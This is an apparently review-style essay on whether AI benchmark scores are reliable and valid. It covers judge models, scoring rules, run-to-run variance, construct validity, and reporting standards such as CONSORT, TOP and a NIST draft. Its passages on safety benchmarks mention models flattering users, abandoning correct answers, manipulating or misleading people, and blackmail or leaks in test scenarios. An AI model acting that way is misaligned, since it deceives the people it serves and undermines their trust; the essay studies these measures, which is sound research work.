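Many open-ended questions, such as a request for advice from someone in distress, have no single answer to match, so benchmarks often use a second language model as the judge. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to repeat an evaluation of mental-health responses, but its judge models were no longer available. They replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the new judges grade the same responses.

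The new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores dropped most for empathy and active listening and less for safety. A developer who compared a new chatbot's score from these judges with older published results would therefore see a decline caused by the change of judges.

Rankings were more stable than scores. In a comparison of responses from three models and from people, all eight judges ranked the human responses last for empathy. The main difference was that two Llama judges ranked a Llama model above GPT-4.1. But judges could disagree about the order of systems in the middle of the range. For overall quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one version of Mixtral above the chatbot Samantha 1.11 (4.93 and 2.72 out of 10), while Llama 3.3 scored it below (7.20 and 7.65). *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, also found that changing the judge affected the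 scores more than the ranking.

The systems in the mental-health study ranged from weak older models to strong recent ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared nine popular systems and found less stable rankings. Five judges each picked the better response in the same 4,000 pairs, on which users of a public website had already voted. The judges saw each pair in both orders because position can influence the choice.

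| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes | Pairs of systems in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the correlation, Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A random ranking would reverse about 18 pairs, so GPT-6 Luna did only slightly better than chance. The cheaper Claude model's ranking was closer to the voters' than those of the two larger ones, but closer agreement does not make its judgements more correct, since voters may prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one.

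The judge's instructions also affect the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 10 models judge whether 600 answers were accurate. More detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1, but the judges' accuracy rarely changed. This is possible because two judges can make the same number of mistakes even if one mostly passes bad answers and the other mostly fails good ones.

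In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed 43.3% of models' rank positions on SQuAD v2, a reading test with factual answers, but none on a set of open-ended conversations. Perhaps the models scored so closely on SQuAD v2 that a few changed verdicts could reorder them.

### Which answers count in the average

In one task of the cybersecurity audit, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. The benchmark left unreadable answers out of the average, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of what the model knew, because it scored 70.9% with a standard prompt and a more flexible scorer. The TDD experiments had a similar problem with subtasks that programmers never started.

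Researchers who measure something more than once also need a rule for combining the results. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and ranked the models by how consistent their lists were. Some models had answered the same prompts in more than one round of testing. Two reasonable ways of merging these rounds gave different scores for four of the eight models and changed the overall result by 7 points.

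Sarkar also drew new random samples from the prompts and recalculated the ranking each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the first-placed model stayed first in only 68%, and the four in the middle kept their places in 27% to 48%. The published table would not have shown that some of the eight positions were much less certain than others.

### Twenty-three runs of one benchmark

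Rerunning a benchmark without changing anything can also change the score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The benchmark has 95 tasks in which a model must use outside tools, such as databases and web services. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

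That is a lot of variation. If a weighted coin with a 69.4% chance of success had decided every task, the standard deviation would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. The real scores varied at least as much, even though some tasks are surely harder than others and should give the same result every time.

The runs do not show how much of the variation came from the scoring. In each run, the model attempted the tasks again and the judge wrote new criteria for each task, so the same work could pass in one run and fail in the next. To separate the two sources of variation, the researchers would have to store one set of attempts and have the judge score it repeatedly. Han and Kim did this with 500 pairs of responses, each judged three times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time, while GPT-6 Luna did so for 81% of the pairs.

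Repeated runs reduce random error. If two models both vary as much as this one, it would take about 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. More runs would not correct an error that affects every run in the same way. With the five-token limit, GPT-5.4 would have kept scoring about 0.3% however many times anyone repeated the test.

### One configuration for every model?

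An obvious remedy is to run all models with the same published configuration. Berriche and colleagues did this for their eight benchmarks, standardising the prompts, settings and scoring but keeping the questions and stored answers. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on all eight, probably because the original scoring programs had often failed to read its answers. On a general test of computer security, all four specialised security models fell by three to seven places.

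The researchers do not claim that their configuration is the correct one. It relies on a judge model, and they had to make choices that the benchmarks had left open. They could determine only 28 of the 72 settings they needed from the documentation alone.

A shared configuration can also favour some models. Suppose model A scores 80% with one prompt and 70% with another, while model B scores 76% with both. Model A leads by 4 points if a benchmark uses only the first prompt, but trails by 6 if it uses only the second. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of effect. When more structured prompts replaced the fixed ones in HELM, an evaluation framework, scores rose by 6% on average and rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks.

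But letting developers choose their own prompts makes it easy to manipulate the results. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting, with about 40 prompts per task. By choosing the right prompts, someone could put any of the six in first place, including models that normally came last. It is fairer to run every model with the same varied set of prompts and publish the spread of scores as well as the average. Tuning a prompt separately for each model is also reasonable if all developers get the same budget. The score then measures what a model can do with expert help rather than what an ordinary user would get.

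### Fixed checks and several judges

Replacing a judge with a deterministic check removes one source of variation, because the check always gives the same verdict on the same output, but that verdict can still be wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 results from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with LiveMCPBench's judge on 30.5% of tasks and with another benchmark's deterministic checks on 20.0%. In one task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The model correctly answered 708 dollars but failed because the check looked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

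Their own benchmark uses fixed checks for facts, such as whether the model created a file, and a judge only for things like the quality of a message. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 95.5% of its verdicts, and the 19 wrong verdicts were all too strict. The tasks differ from those in the other benchmarks, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for the better agreement.

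Another common suggestion is to use several judges, which Han and Kim tested on 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes clearly favoured one side. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 pairs, but combining them gained nothing because they were wrong about the same pair. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right about only seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left eight verdicts, seven of them right, and no verdict on the other 15 pairs. A second judge can thus filter out a poor judge's errors, but someone without human votes would not know which judge was poor.

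Judges may also share biases. All three of these judges disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of the battles in which each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Some of that excess probably comes from the voters, since each battle had only one vote and an unusual vote would count against all three judges.

### Keeping a benchmark repeatable

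A fixed judge is useful only while it remains available. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) points out that several popular benchmarks relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has been retiring. The researchers' software lets users choose another judge and saves its instructions, settings and individual judgements. They recommend open-weight judges, which users can keep. In their tests, an open-weight version of Gemma 4 agreed with human votes as well as the best commercial judge. Both scored only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but the researchers' own judgements reached only about 0.2.

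The models under test can also become unavailable. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody can run the same study again. Sarkar had saved 293 of the raw outputs, which other researchers can still score with a different rule.

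## AI benchmarks: whether the score measures what its name says

A benchmark can mark every answer correctly and still measure something other than the ability it is named after. Mathematics exams that forbid calculators, for example, use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. If researchers turn such an exam into a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, a model that makes mistakes with large numbers can get full marks. Changing the prompt, the extraction rule or the judge would not reveal this weakness, because none of the questions tests for it.

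### What researchers report about their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

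| What the authors did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used at least some questions because they were easy to get | 39.3% |
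| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness, which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the articles therefore had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Of the articles, 42.6% reused questions from older benchmarks, along with any faults in them, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

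The figure for construct validity is generous, since it includes articles that only argued that their design captured what users want. All the percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts who independently coded a sample of 46 articles averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

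Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark authors. Authors should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, and explain any reuse of old ones. They should also check whether the questions were in the models' training data, report uncertainty, study the models' mistakes, and argue for the benchmark's validity.

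Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its creators wanted to measure reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. A benchmark could accept an expression such as 3 × 6 and calculate the result itself, so that a multiplication error would not count as a failure of reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but they want a clearer argument before anyone uses it to support claims about logical reasoning in general.

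### A statistical model of capabilities

One of the reviewers, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate capabilities from many scores at once. If several tasks require the same capability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and this link should be weaker for tasks that require something else. Psychologists express this idea with a latent factor model:

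$$x_i = \sum_k L_{ik} f_k + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on task $i$, and $f_k$ is its level of an unobserved capability $k$. The loading $L_{ik}$ is how much the task depends on that capability, and $e_i$ is the part of the score specific to the task, such as the effect of an awkward answer format. Researchers observe only the scores, so they estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between tasks.

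Earlier teams who applied this method to language models found one factor that influenced almost every score. One team, Ilić and Gignac (2024), called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. A psychologist who tested children aged 5 to 15 and ignored their ages might similarly mistake age for general ability.

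Kearns therefore makes two changes. The first is to convert the scores so that they allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%. Apart from constants that shift and stretch the scale, the conversion is

$$y_i = \log\frac{x_i - c_i}{1 - x_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the share of correct answers expected from guessing. With two answer options, $c_i$ is 0.5. Improving from 65% to 75% then adds 0.85 to the converted score, while improving from 85% to 95% adds 1.35.

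The second change is to let each capability depend on the model's number of parameters, $n$:

$$f_k = w_k \log n + \varepsilon_k \qquad\qquad y_i = \sum_k L_{ik} f_k + e_i$$

The term $\varepsilon_k$ is how far a model's capability is above or below what its size predicts. So a model can do well on a task because it is large, because it is unusually capable for its size, or because something specific to the task suits it.

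Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The public leaderboard that supplied the data shows only one overall score for these tasks, so Kearns used the detailed results behind it.

In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with converted scores and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve the model on two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity, although the fit itself became slightly worse.

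The second test measured how well the method predicted scores. Kearns left out one task, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how those scores depended on the capabilities. Kearns then used that relationship to predict the top 20%, repeated the procedure for all 19 tasks, and compared the results with those of two older methods.

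| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, which make no allowance for task-specific error | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Kearns's model and the principal components both beat size alone on every task, so scores on other tasks contain useful information that size does not. It is much less certain that Kearns's model is better than the principal components. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

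Kearns calls the results construct-valid estimates of capabilities, as far as these tasks allow. That is a strong description, since Kearns interpreted the factors only after seeing which tasks they influenced. All the tasks are also multiple choice and come from one collection, so a factor could partly reflect skill at that format. Predicting one puzzle from 18 others doesn't show that the same capability helps with work outside the collection.

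### Safety scores that follow capability

A model's size and general ability can also affect scores meant to measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning that measures of one construct should agree with each other more than with measures of something else. The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks, leaving out four that hardly separated the models and four whose rankings depended on the answer format.

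One of the 48 is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't provide enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

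The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were also hard to tell apart, because correlations between the two groups were about as strong as correlations within each group. General ability may again explain this, since the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for the advantage that stronger models have on almost any task.

Later work shows that the link with capability depends on how researchers define the trait. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give true answers, as a benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability. It also cites MASK, a newer honesty benchmark whose creators found no correlation with capability. These findings are compatible because a model can give a wrong answer without lying, and can also lie when it knows the right one.

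The link can even depend on how researchers summarise a single set of answers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at .71 with scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but the share of safe records that the model labelled safe correlated with MMLU scores at only .16.

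R-Judge's official measure, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

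### Measuring sycophancy in three ways

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three small open models at each stage of training, using three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion. ELEPHANT covers requests for advice and counts responses that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

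The table shows the change in sycophancy, in percentage points. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of good responses, and later training includes learning from preferences between responses.

| Stage and behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning: gives up correct answers | −12.5 | −17.9 | −8.1 |
| Instruction tuning: sides with opinions | +20.4 | +8.0 | +12.7 |
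| Instruction tuning: flatters when giving advice | +35.4 | +31.0 | +27.0 |
| Later training: gives up correct answers | −10.8 | +7.4 | −5.2 |
| Later training: sides with opinions | −0.1 | +13.9 | +8.7 |
| Later training: flatters when giving advice | −2.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

Instruction tuning made all three models less sycophantic by the first measure and more so by the other two. Some of this contrast may come from the method, because models without instruction tuning often write incoherent replies, which the researchers had to filter out. That problem does not affect the later stages, where the measures still disagree about Tülu 3. A developer who used only SycEval would conclude that later training had made Tülu 3 less sycophantic, while one who used only the opinion benchmark would conclude that it had made the model more sycophantic.

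The measures agree more on which finished model is worst. OLMo 3 scores highest on two of them and ties for highest on the third, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that studies define sycophancy differently and rarely ask people whether a response seems sycophantic. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the SycEval benchmark changes the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes it hard to tell which one a model responds to.

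### Do rankings agree across safety tests?

Other researchers have compared whole rankings. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured manipulation by six models in settings such as a debate, a sales conversation and a negotiation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine on traits such as anger and fear. The last two report Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement among several rankings. With $m$ rankings, it converts to an average correlation between pairs of rankings:

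$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The table gives these averages and the correlations from the other two studies.

| Study | What the rankings compare | Models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two tests of harmful compliance | 19 | 0.72 |
| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Each of 11 traits in five contexts | 9 | 0.58 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Manipulation in five settings | 6 | 0.06 |
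| Wang and colleagues | Recognising safe actions; not completing harmful tasks | 18 | 0.02 |
| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* | Four agent-safety benchmarks covering three kinds of risk | 12 | −0.20 |

The highest agreement is between two tests of nearly the same behaviour, whether a model carries out harmful requests. That figure is adjusted for the models' general knowledge, and its interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). The last two rows compare different behaviours that people often group together as "safety". Their correlations are low, so a buyer could not use one of these benchmarks in place of another, though this does not mean that any of them is invalid.

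The disagreement about manipulation may also come partly from what Zaman and colleagues measured. In the debate, every model had to argue for a false claim, and the score was how far it moved the jurors' beliefs. In the sales conversation, the score was the share of misleading or false answers. The debate score is closer to a measure of skill and the sales score to a measure of willingness to mislead, and a persuasive model isn't necessarily dishonest. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study with human participants in which the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after accounting for basic skills such as staying on topic.

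Small samples make such correlations unreliable. Two unrelated rankings of six models will typically still have a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe actions and avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

AgentHarm, one of the tests of harmful compliance, gives an agent a harmful task and scores how much of it the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models but was one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge, so incompetence may have contributed to its result. Attack success rates also depend on which attempts researchers count, because some studies leave out those that produced no valid output.

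Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often correlated weakly or even negatively with each other. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared construct did. For example, a model's scores for racial and gender bias on one benchmark tended to be more alike than its scores for gender bias on two benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske had found the same pattern when schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty.

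*Pressure Reveals Character* found, by contrast, that a single general factor connected 37 behaviours related to alignment, including honesty and resistance to manipulation. It tested all 37 with one evaluation framework, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method. The result could also reflect real differences between developers, since a company that trains its models carefully for honesty may take care over other behaviours too.

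### Do psychologists' methods work for AI?

Bean and colleagues and Desai and colleagues want benchmark developers to adopt the methods that psychologists use to validate tests, because both fields try to measure constructs. The BBQ result supports this approach, since accuracy alone would not have shown that the benchmark was closer to a test of reasoning than of bias. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also applies these methods. It develops a questionnaire about how sycophantic a conversation is and refines it in three studies with human raters.

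Kearns accepts the basic method but warns against treating language models as a population of people. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the published ones are not a representative sample. The range of models changes quickly, so a factor found this year may not appear in the next generation. Many models are also near copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns used 4,395 models without such a filter.

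Questionnaires written for people may also mean something different when a model answers them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' descriptions of their own personality with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, and found that the two did not match. Zaman and colleagues go further and suggest that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. They tested six models and the scores varied widely, so their data give only limited support to that conclusion.

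These objections apply less to the sycophancy scale. Its developers studied how people judge conversations, so they did not need to assume that models resemble a human population. The objections matter more for factor models, whose results depend directly on which models are in the sample. Desai and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping related models when they calculated uncertainty, and found similar patterns among models released before and after October 2024.

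An alternative is to judge a score by how well it predicts something users care about. Wang and colleagues take this view, treating validity as a property of a particular use of a score. In their data, general knowledge scores correlated at +.60 with success on retail tasks, but at −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. A shop could therefore use the knowledge score to help choose a competent assistant, but a buyer looking for the safest one could choose badly by relying on it.

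Testing whether a benchmark score predicts a real outcome works best when the outcome is trustworthy, such as maintainers' decisions on whether to merge an agent's code. Real cases of deception or serious misuse may be too rare or too hard to detect, so researchers have to predict the result of another artificial test. A score can also predict well for the wrong reason. If more capable models score higher on BBQ and also give fewer biased answers, BBQ accuracy might predict bias for a while, but could stop once developers trained their models on similar questions.

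For tests that lack such an outcome, Cronbach and Meehl's approach of examining the whole pattern of correlations is still useful. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores for each question, so a developer with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check which existing benchmarks it resembles. Testing how well the new benchmark predicts real use would require records of what models did after release, which benchmark data do not contain.

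## What reporting standards ask for, and whether it is enough

The reanalyses in the earlier sections were possible because someone had kept the programs, item scores or model outputs and let other researchers use them. Reporting standards are meant to make this routine. They list what researchers should describe or share, and journals and government bodies decide how strictly to apply them. Under most current standards, researchers should describe the measurement well, but few standards require them to share the material needed to repeat it.

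### Six questions about every measure

Flake and Fried call a measurement decision questionable if it raises doubts about whether the measure, and therefore the study's conclusion, is valid. The term covers honest omissions as well as attempts to mislead. A researcher who drops two items from a questionnaire may have a good reason, but readers can't judge the reason if the article doesn't mention the change. Flake and Fried want researchers to answer six questions.

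| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What is the construct? | A definition and the theory behind it |
| Why and how did you choose this measure? | The reasons, and existing evidence that the measure is valid |
| What exactly was the measure? | Source, version, number and wording of items, answer format, how participants received it |
| How did you turn answers into scores? | Any recoding, the items in each score, the calculation |
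| Did you modify the measure? | Each change, the reason, and whether it came before or after data collection |
| Did you create the measure for this study? | Why no existing measure would do, and any evidence of validity |

Naming a well-known instrument isn't enough to answer the third question. The Hamilton depression scale has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items, so "a score of 15 on the Hamilton scale" could describe very different patients. The choice of scale also affects findings that seem to be facts about people. In one meta-analysis that Flake and Fried cite, the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −.44 to −.19, depending on which scales the researchers used.

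Articles often leave these details out. Flake and two colleagues checked 433 scales in a random sample of studies published in 2014 in a leading journal of social psychology. The articles gave no source for 40% of the scales, no number of items for 19%, and no answer format for 9%. In a related review of 500 measures, researchers had created 18 by merging two separate measures because the answers were consistent with each other. As the ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy showed, consistent answers can reflect something other than what researchers meant to measure.

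Researchers also commonly invent their own measures. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, used 43 multi-item scales. The original researchers seem to have invented 34 of them for their own studies, without evidence of validity.

### More than 150 scores for one aggression task

Psychologists often study aggression in the laboratory with the competitive reaction time task. Participants believe they are playing against someone in another room to see who can press a button faster. Before each round they choose how loud a blast of noise the loser will hear, and often how long it will last. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

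A game of 25 rounds produces up to 50 numbers per person, which the researcher has to reduce to a score. In the following invented example, two participants choose volumes from 1 to 10 over four rounds.

| | Volumes chosen | First blast | Average | Blasts of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9, 2, 2, 3 | 9 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Dev | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Carla is more aggressive by the first blast and by the number of very loud blasts, but Dev is more aggressive by the average. Each score is defensible. The first blast comes before the opponent has done anything, so it may reflect unprovoked aggression, while the average also includes retaliation.

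In *Press CRTT to Measure Aggressive Behavior* (2014), Elson, Mohseni and colleagues compared methods of scoring the Competitive Reaction Time Task (CRTT). They knew of at least 13 methods, and when they applied them to data from three studies, the size and statistical significance of the effects differed widely. Elson later counted over 150 methods in 130 publications, a figure Flake and Fried cite.

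This variety does not prove that researchers tried several scores and reported the one that gave the result they wanted. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the flexibility because it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses, and a study of retaliation does need a different score from a study of unprovoked aggression. But this only justifies choosing a score to fit the hypothesis. Choosing after seeing the data makes a false positive more likely, as with the 17 Hamilton items, and a reader of the finished article usually can't tell when the researcher chose.

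Researchers can deal with both problems with little effort. If they register the formula before collecting data, readers know that the results did not influence it. If they also publish the volume and duration that each participant chose in each round, anyone who prefers another formula can apply it within minutes.

### What each released item makes possible

The table below lists what a research team can release about a measurement and why others need each item. The second column gives each item for the F-Secure experiment on test-driven development, as Uyaguari and colleagues rescored it.

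| Item | At F-Secure | Recalculation | Re-measurement | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The 48 programs, labelled by developer and method | – | Needed | – |
| Instrument | The two test suites | – | Needed to repeat the original scoring | Needed |
| Protocol | Rules for changing code that doesn't fit the tests | – | Needed to repeat the original scoring | Needed |
| Derived data | Assertions passed and quality score for each program | Needed | Useful for comparison | – |
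| Scoring and analysis code | The quality formula and the statistical model | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Versions | Editions of the suites and of the software that runs them | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Measurer | Two doctoral students who could tell which method each developer had used | – | Needed to interpret a difference | Needed |

Replication also requires things that have nothing to do with scoring, such as the task descriptions and the content of the training course.

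The level of detail in derived data determines what others can check. The final quality scores alone let them try a different statistical model, and the number of assertions passed in each subtask also lets them switch between the two quality formulas that the F-Secure articles used.

A team that can preserve only one item should usually preserve the raw data. Other researchers can write a new test suite or work out a formula from its description, but they can't recreate the programs that 24 developers wrote in 2013. Labels recording who wrote each program and by which method matter just as much, because the programs can't be used to estimate an effect without them.

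### Standards for trials, journals and software research

CONSORT is the main reporting guideline for randomised trials. The current version, CONSORT 2025, has 30 items and includes some of the content of CONSORT-Outcomes 2022, an extension with 17 items about outcomes. For each planned outcome, authors should report the variable (such as the total score on the Hamilton scale), the form in which they analyse it (such as the change since the start of treatment), how they summarise it for a group (such as the average) and the time point.

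If a trial's registration mentioned only "depressive symptoms", the researchers could later use the total score, the depressed-mood item or a six-item scale. They could analyse the final score, the change in score, or whether a patient's score fell by half, and they could take the ratings from week 4, 6 or 8. These choices give 27 possible results (3 × 3 × 3), whereas a registration that followed CONSORT's list would allow only one.

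CONSORT-Outcomes also calls for evidence that the instrument is reliable and valid in similar patients, and for a statement of who assessed the outcome and with what training. Under CONSORT 2025, authors should state where and how others can obtain anonymised patient records and statistical code. Authors who will not release anything can say so, because CONSORT governs only what they report.

The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, which journals can adopt as policy, do cover sharing. *TOP 2025*, by Grant, Corker and colleagues, presents the current version, which replaced one from 2015. It covers seven research practices, including sharing materials, data and analysis code. Mellor, Corker and Stewart explain that every practice now has the same three levels: disclose, share and cite, and certify. A journal that adopts the lowest level for data requires authors only to say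 whether the data are available. At the next level authors must share them, and at the highest an independent party confirms that they have.

How much others can check then depends on what a journal accepts as "data". If the F-Secure team had posted only its table of quality scores, it could have claimed to have shared the data, even though nobody could have used the table to try another test suite. TOP also has separate standards for independent verification of results, including one for computational reproducibility, which corresponds to recalculation.

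Corker (2025), in *TOP 2025*, lists poor reliability of scoring among the reasons for revising the 2015 guidelines and takes it as a sign that some of the standards were unclear. According to *Consistent and precise description of research outputs*, researchers had also used "preregistration" for different documents written at different times, sometimes without registering the study. TOP 2025 no longer uses the term.

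In software engineering, the ACM SIGSOFT empirical standards give reviewers a separate checklist for each research method, with criteria sorted into essential, desirable and extraordinary. Few of the 18 experiments on test-driven development published their test cases, but most of the 18 appeared before these standards, so the missing test cases are weak evidence about whether the standards work.

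### Standards for AI evaluations

The rules for AI evaluations are newer and mostly voluntary. One exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing a systemic risk, and to document the results. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March. No final version seems to have appeared. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, check whether the benchmark measures it directly or only measures a proxy, report uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond what was tested.

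The draft is more cautious about raw data. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft classes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton comment asks NIST to treat them as essential for evaluating safety. In one example from their own work, the Princeton researchers had a language model check the transcripts of AI agents on a customer-service benchmark against a list of rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which nobody could have learned from the agents' overall scores. The researchers could measure rule violations from the existing transcripts, without running the agents again.

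*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside organisations that test models with existing benchmarks. The document recommends scoring every model's outputs by the same criteria, even if the evaluator adapts the prompts to each model. Evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules during the evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The document does not cover AI agents or the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with a case like METR's, where the main question was what a passing score meant.

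STREAM, published in 2025, is narrower and sets out what AI developers should report about tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

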